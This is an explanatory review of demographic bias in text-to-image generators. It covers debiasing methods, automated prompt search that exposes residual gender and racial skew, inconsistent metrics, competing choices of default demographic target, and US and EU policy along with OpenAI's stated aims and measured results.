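Balancing two traits separately can also leave some combinations out. If half of a model's figures are white women and half are Black men, its gender and racial splits are even, but it never draws a Black woman. Fine-tuning for combinations of traits reduced Shen and colleagues' measure of this imbalance from 0.21 to 0.06, while fine-tuning for race alone reduced it only to 0.14. Gandikota and colleagues show how such gaps can arise when a correction for one trait shifts another. Stable Diffusion drew 48% men for "a black person" but 96% men for "a native american person", so adding Native American figures to correct a racial default would also add men. *MIST* (2024) tries to avoid such effects by editing gender and race together, through the marker that ends the prompt.

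When a prompt names a group, a debiasing method should leave that choice alone. The evidence that methods do this is encouraging but thin. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned model still drew women for "a beautiful painting of woman", and drew more Asian women than before, though not more Black or Indian women. Park and colleagues designed FairPro, which rewrites a generator's system prompt, to keep the traits a user names and vary only the others. This extra step increased computation by 5% in Qwen-Image and 23% in SANA 1.5. In their example of "a male art teacher", the figures remained men. Both this and Shen and colleagues' result are examples rather than success rates. *FairImagen* (2025) proposes a method that edits the output of a finished model's components without retraining, and lists weaker prompt fidelity as a general drawback of that approach.

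### Searching for prompts that bring the skew back

A developer can test only so many prompts by hand, and a debiased model may do well on those and badly on others. Plitsis and colleagues built Bias-Guided Prompt Search, released in December 2025, to find the others automatically. A language model writes a prompt word by word, with instructions not to mention gender or race. At each step the method considers several continuations, runs the image model on them, and uses simple classifiers to read from its activations whether a man, for instance, is likely to appear. It keeps the continuations with the highest values of

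log P(s) + λ log [average P(A = a | s)],

where s is the prompt, P(s) is how likely the language model is to write it, and the average is the estimated probability, over several random starts, that the figure has trait a. A larger λ puts more weight on the skew and less on natural wording.

The language term keeps the prompts readable. An older method that optimised only for the trait produced strings like "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody". In the gender tests on the original and fine-tuned models, at least 93% of that method's prompts revealed the gender.

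Plitsis and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 in its original form, after Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, and with DiffLens. They generated 100 prompts with each method, removed those that revealed the trait, and made ten pictures from each of the rest. The table shows the share of men when the aim was to produce men.

| Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' test occupations | 53% | 49% | 31% |
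| Written by a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Written by a language model told to favour men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search | 91% | 76% | 67% |

Both debiased models could still produce a clear male majority from prompts that didn't state a gender. In the fine-tuned model, a prompt that included "bespectacled scientist in a modern laboratory" produced only men, while one for a "futuristic lab scientist" with a lab coat and goggles produced only women. Small changes in wording also affected the original model, where adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

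The search accounts for only part of the effect. For the fine-tuned model, its 76% is within the margin of error of the 73% from a language model simply told to favour men. The search made a much larger difference for DiffLens, where it revealed a male majority that the other prompts did not.

The other skews were harder to bring back. When the aim was to produce women, the fine-tuned model drew only 42% women, fewer than it drew for the ordinary test occupations. For race, the search brought back less of the skew than prompts that a language model wrote without guidance. The white share in the fine-tuned model was 28% for the test occupations, 40% with the search and 48% with the unguided prompts. Ordinary variation in wording was therefore enough to undo much of the racial correction, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' weaker results on web captions.

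Some of the prompts may also not have been neutral. The method's examples for the original model include an engineer in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl" and a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being". The researchers used a language model to help remove prompts that revealed gender before counting, and discarded 22% of those that the search had written to make the fine-tuned model produce men. But a filter that looks for pronouns and gendered names could miss a clue such as a dress. The dress strongly hints at a woman, so drawing one isn't the same failure as drawing only men for "a scientist".

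The debiasing weakened on new prompts, but even under the search the fine-tuned model remained less skewed than the original, with 76% men compared with 91%.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Researchers score the same pictures in different ways. If 80% of the figures are men and the target is an even split, the imbalance is 0.6, but the discrepancy that Chuang and colleagues use is 0.42. *Who Defines Fairness?* uses the alignment error

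Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the observed share of group i and qᵢ is its target share, which would give 0.18.

Even within one study, scores can mislead when traits have different numbers of groups. Shen and colleagues average the differences in frequency between all pairs of groups. A model that draws only one group scores 1 with their two gender groups but 0.5 with their four racial groups. The original model's racial score of 0.42 was therefore closer to the worst possible result than its gender score of 0.67.

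The studies also divide people into different groups. Shen and colleagues combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one category because their classifiers could not reliably tell them apart. A model could meet the target for that category with white faces alone. Chuang and colleagues counted Latino people separately. Gandikota and colleagues listed American Indian and Native American as two categories. *Who Defines Fairness?* measured skin tone instead of race.

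The studies also used different classifiers. Chuang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on FairFace photographs worked poorly on generated pictures, so they used CLIP instead. Shen and colleagues trained their classifiers on photographs from FairFace and CelebA. Gandikota and colleagues used CLIP both to adjust their model and to score it, so CLIP's mistakes could make their method look more effective than it is.

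Smith and colleagues conclude that the field has no standard benchmark for debiasing, and that missing code for some important methods prevents proper comparisons. They find that most studies which set a target, such as an even split, don't say how close a model must come to pass, so almost any reduction in skew can count as success. They recommend testing five things together: bias reduction, image quality, fit to the prompt, performance on unseen concepts and side effects. Shen and colleagues tested most of these in 2023 but did not set a pass mark.

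### Whether any method works on commercial systems

There is no good public evidence that any of these methods works on a current commercial generator. Outside researchers can't edit the embeddings, layers or activations of GPT Image or Nano Banana, because the companies don't release the models. Bias-Guided Prompt Search also needs access to activations, so outsiders can't use it in this form to check the companies' own corrections. Plitsis and colleagues extended it to newer open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and found prompts that skewed gender in them too.

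Rewriting prompts is the main debiasing method that works without access to the model's internals. *Who Defines Fairness?* divides a set of pictures among prompts such as "a doctor with light skin" and "a doctor with dark skin" in proportion to a declared target. It tested this with 36 prompts on four models and found that skin tones moved in the intended direction. The only closed commercial system among the four was DALL-E 2, from 2022. The method should work at least as well on newer generators, which follow explicit requests more closely, but this would need testing.

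Google and OpenAI may already use similar methods internally. If they do, those methods did not produce a racially balanced default in the versions Balestri tested in January 2026.

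## Which default a model should have

Every debiasing method needs a target, and most of the studies above aimed for an even split. Smith and colleagues criticise some audits for adopting that target without justifying it. But a developer who sets no target still ships a default, which is whatever the training data, filters and tuning produced. The choice also affects viewers. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed what people believed about the real make-up of a group, as AlDahoul and colleagues found with beards.

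### Prompts with one right answer

Some prompts leave the model little choice about traits. "The Founding Fathers" refers to particular white men, so a generator that draws one as a Black woman without being asked has made a factual error. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a separate test for such prompts, in which GPT-4o's image generator produced the expected traits 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. If a user asks for a Founding Father of another race, OpenAI expects the model to comply.

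The wording of a prompt can also determine the right default, even when history isn't involved. Someone who asks for "a typical American nurse" wants the most common kind, so a model can reasonably make the nurse a woman every time. Someone who asks for "four American nurses chosen at random" wants a sample, so the correct default is to draw the nurses' traits according to their real-world shares.

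Many historical prompts are less clear-cut. A few women practised surgery in 1900, so an occasional woman among pictures of "a surgeon in 1900" would be accurate, but an even split would not. OpenAI's test provides little evidence about these cases, because it uses only prompts for which every picture should show the same traits. The targets below are for open prompts such as "a surgeon".

### Equal shares

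A model that shows each group equally often, which researchers call demographic parity, lets users see every group without having to name it. A user who wants a female surgeon is as likely to get one by default as a user who wants a male one. This target requires no statistics, and it doesn't reproduce a profession's history of exclusion in new pictures.

When a model shows groups in equal shares, the size of each share depends on how the developer divides people. If the groups are white, Black and Asian, each gets a third. If the developer splits the Asian group into East, South and Southeast Asian, each of the five groups gets 20%, so Asian people make up 60% of the pictures and white people 20%. Equal shares can also give a false impression of a job. Half of the preschool teachers in the pictures would be men, about 17 times the real share in the United States.

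### Real-world shares

Pictures that match real-world proportions neither hide nor exaggerate an imbalance, and anyone can check them against published figures. Early generators were far from this target. According to Smith and colleagues, Naik and Nushi found in 2023 that pictures of only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce statistics.

A default that matches "the real world" depends on which population the developer chooses. For "a person", white people would be a minority if the target were the world and a majority if it were the United States. For "a friendly person", there are no statistics to match. Even where statistics exist, they may not settle what a picture should show. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, the figures for white, Black, Asian and Hispanic registered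 nurses total 107.2% because Hispanic people can be of any race, so a developer would still have to decide what the Hispanic nurses look like.

The two targets differ most for jobs held mostly by one gender. They are nearly the same for the gender of "a person", since about half the world's people are women. The gender defaults Balestri found in Gemini and GPT Image 1.5 are far from both targets, so a developer could improve them a great deal before having to choose between the two.

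### Why a proportionate default can look uniform

A generator can match real-world shares exactly and still seem to draw only one gender. In 2025, women made up 87.3% of registered nurses in the United States. (The annual figure leaves out October, USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?* explains, because of the federal shutdown.) If each picture independently has an 87.3% chance of showing a woman, the chance that four pictures all show women is

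0.873⁴ ≈ 0.58.

If about 87% of nurses are women, a model that draws nurses in that proportion has a 57% chance of showing only women in a set of four pictures. A user who sees four women therefore can't tell whether the model is proportionate or never draws male nurses. Even with a proportionate model, the user would need 23 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one man.

The table applies the same calculation to other jobs, using the US figures for 2025.

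| Occupation | Women | Chance that four pictures all show the majority gender |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 97.1% | 89% |
| Firefighters | 5.1% | 81% |
| Mechanical engineers | 11.2% | 62% |
| Registered nurses | 87.3% | 58% |
| Software developers | 20.3% | 40% |
| Surgeons | 25.9% | 30% |

Coordinating the four pictures instead of drawing them independently helps only a little. Men make up 12.7% of nurses, so a set of four should include 0.51 men on average. Spreading them as evenly as possible would put one man in 51% of sets and none in the other 49%, so almost half of users would still see only women. Putting a man in every set would raise men's share to 25%, about twice the real figure.

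### A varied set, or a question

Some developers might accept that distortion to show users that they have a choice. Given four varied pictures of nurses, a user can pick the one that fits, even if the set doesn't represent the workforce. This would help people who never notice that the default left something out.

A menu needs more than one picture, however, and many requests produce only one. Some current systems could offer a menu, since the thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make several images from a single prompt, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026). But four pictures would still leave out most combinations of traits, because two genders and seven racial categories already make 14, before counting age or disability.

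The system could instead ask the user what the nurse should look like. This is especially useful when the picture will represent a real team or a particular patient group. But many users don't care and would find the question tiresome, and when a program requests thousands of pictures, nobody is there to answer. The developer also has to decide which traits to ask about, and every other trait keeps its default.

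### The user's location

OpenAI's 2025 card describes an "eventual goal" of making the results of underspecified prompts more local to each user. A nurse generated for a Lagos clinic's leaflet would then look like the nurses people meet in Lagos, and users outside the United States would no longer have to include their country in every prompt. Location also gives developers a practical way to choose which population to match.

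A user's location doesn't reveal whom the picture is for, since a teacher in Helsinki may be preparing a lesson about Kenya. Matching the local majority would also mean that members of minorities have to specify their own group more often, at least if the developer copied local shares. If the system localises a prompt by adding the country's name, it may also add that country's clichés, such as the snow and pine trees that Urman and colleagues found in revised prompts about Finland.

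### A target the user chooses

*Who Defines Fairness?* (April 2026) describes a system that lets the user choose the target distribution. The options include equal shares, statistics for a country or the whole world, and shares the user sets. If the user chooses statistics, GPT-4o supplies the groups and their proportions, with sources and a confidence score. If the target is 30% Black doctors and the user wants 50 pictures, 15 of the rewritten prompts specify a Black doctor. When GPT-4o has no reliable figures, as for "a happy person", the system uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types unless the user sets something else.

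The researchers tested this mainly on Realistic Vision 5.1, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion. The target was an equal share of pictures, 16.7%, for each of six skin types. For high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon, the two darkest types rose from under 2% to 30% of the pictures, while fair skin (Type II) fell from 69% to 27%. The results were closer to the target for prompts about crime, such as "a person with a criminal record", where the prompts named skin tones directly. Each type ended up within two percentage points of its target.

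The researchers also scored how far the pictures were from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, from 0 for equal shares to about 0.67 if every picture fell in one band. The average score over 30 occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030 in Realistic Vision and from 0.147 to 0.013 in SDXL Turbo. These scores are less reliable than the shares. The starting score for high-status jobs is 0.179, but the paper's formula gives at least 0.225 from the reported shares. For DALL-E 2, the reported percentage improvements for the three groups of jobs don't follow from the scores beside them.

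The researchers give no comparable score for users who choose real-world statistics as the target. Those statistics are broken down by racial group, but the researchers measured only skin tone, so they report only the direction of the change. The paper therefore shows that users can shift the distribution, but not how closely the result would match, for example, the racial mix of American doctors.

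In one of the tests, a target changed how many Black people appeared, but the model still drew them with very little variety in skin tone. The researchers asked for 80% Black people, or 40 pictures out of 50. The darkest skin type appeared in 43 of the results, which must have included at least 33 of the 40 pictures of Black people, and no picture had either of the next two darkest types.

Letting users choose respects their differing views and leaves a record that others can check. A default is still needed, because many people never open a settings menu. In the researchers' tests, the default was world statistics where GPT-4o could find them. Users could also choose a target that excludes a group, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

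### No demographic intervention

A developer could also leave the demographics unadjusted. The model would follow the prompt and fill in the rest from what it learned in training, so the company wouldn't be imposing its view of a fair society on millions of users who hadn't asked for it. This policy would avoid the errors that made Gemini's pictures notorious in 2024.

It is hard to decide what counts as an intervention, because CLIP filters, content filters and preference tuning all change who appears, although developers adopt them for other reasons. When OpenAI reweighted its training images for DALL-E 2, it was undoing a skew that its own content filter had made worse. A strict rule against demographic adjustment would have forbidden the reweighting even though it allowed the filter. Such a rule makes most sense as a limit on hidden changes to a user's prompt, because it is at least clear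 what the user wrote.

### Government rules

The United States has adopted a limited version of this last position for the software its agencies buy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. The order says that one major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also criticizes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could cover outputs for open prompts such as "a doctor".

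The order lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must prioritize historical accuracy when users want factual information. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order doesn't define a correct demographic mix, and it describes the government as hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

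The second principle treats deliberate and accidental defaults differently. A hidden instruction to vary people's race could break it, whereas a model that draws almost only white people because of its training data probably would not. Because the principle makes an exception for visible judgments, there is a good argument that a system would comply if it showed users its target and its revised prompts, even if the target were equal shares.

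The guidance that followed, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) from the White House Office of Management and Budget, relies mainly on disclosure. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, resources for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests. For image generators, agencies need to apply the guidance only "where practicable". Many image systems use a language model to rewrite prompts, so the stricter rules for language models might also affect image defaults, but the guidance doesn't address this case.

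The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance also sets no numerical test, so an agency could receive every required document and still not know what kind of person the model draws when asked for "a nurse".

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't set a demographic target for image generators either. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Its main rule for generated pictures is that they must carry a machine-readable mark identifying them as artificial.

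### What developers say they want

In its 2025 card, OpenAI says that when a prompt leaves out details, the model should reflect "a relevant range of possibilities" instead of always choosing the most common demographics. It adds that there is no single correct balance and that its choices may not match the population of any particular region. This aim rules out a default that never varies, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to representing groups equally or in their real-world proportions.

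By OpenAI's own measurements, the model fell well short of even that modest aim on gender. For prompts about one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 79% of the people it drew were male, down from 86% in DALL-E 3, and 67% were white, down from 90%. OpenAI also made 20 pictures for each prompt and checked whether they varied at all. Gender varied for only 46% of the prompts, and race for 85%. If a model drew nurses in their real proportions, all 20 pictures would show the same gender only about 7% of the time, but with OpenAI's model this happened for more than half the prompts.

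OpenAI has since published less about the subject. Its 2026 system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 report how often the systems block sexual, violent or hateful pictures, but they include no demographic results and state no aim for unspecified traits. The 2025 aim may still apply, but readers can't tell from the newer cards whether the models have come any closer to it.
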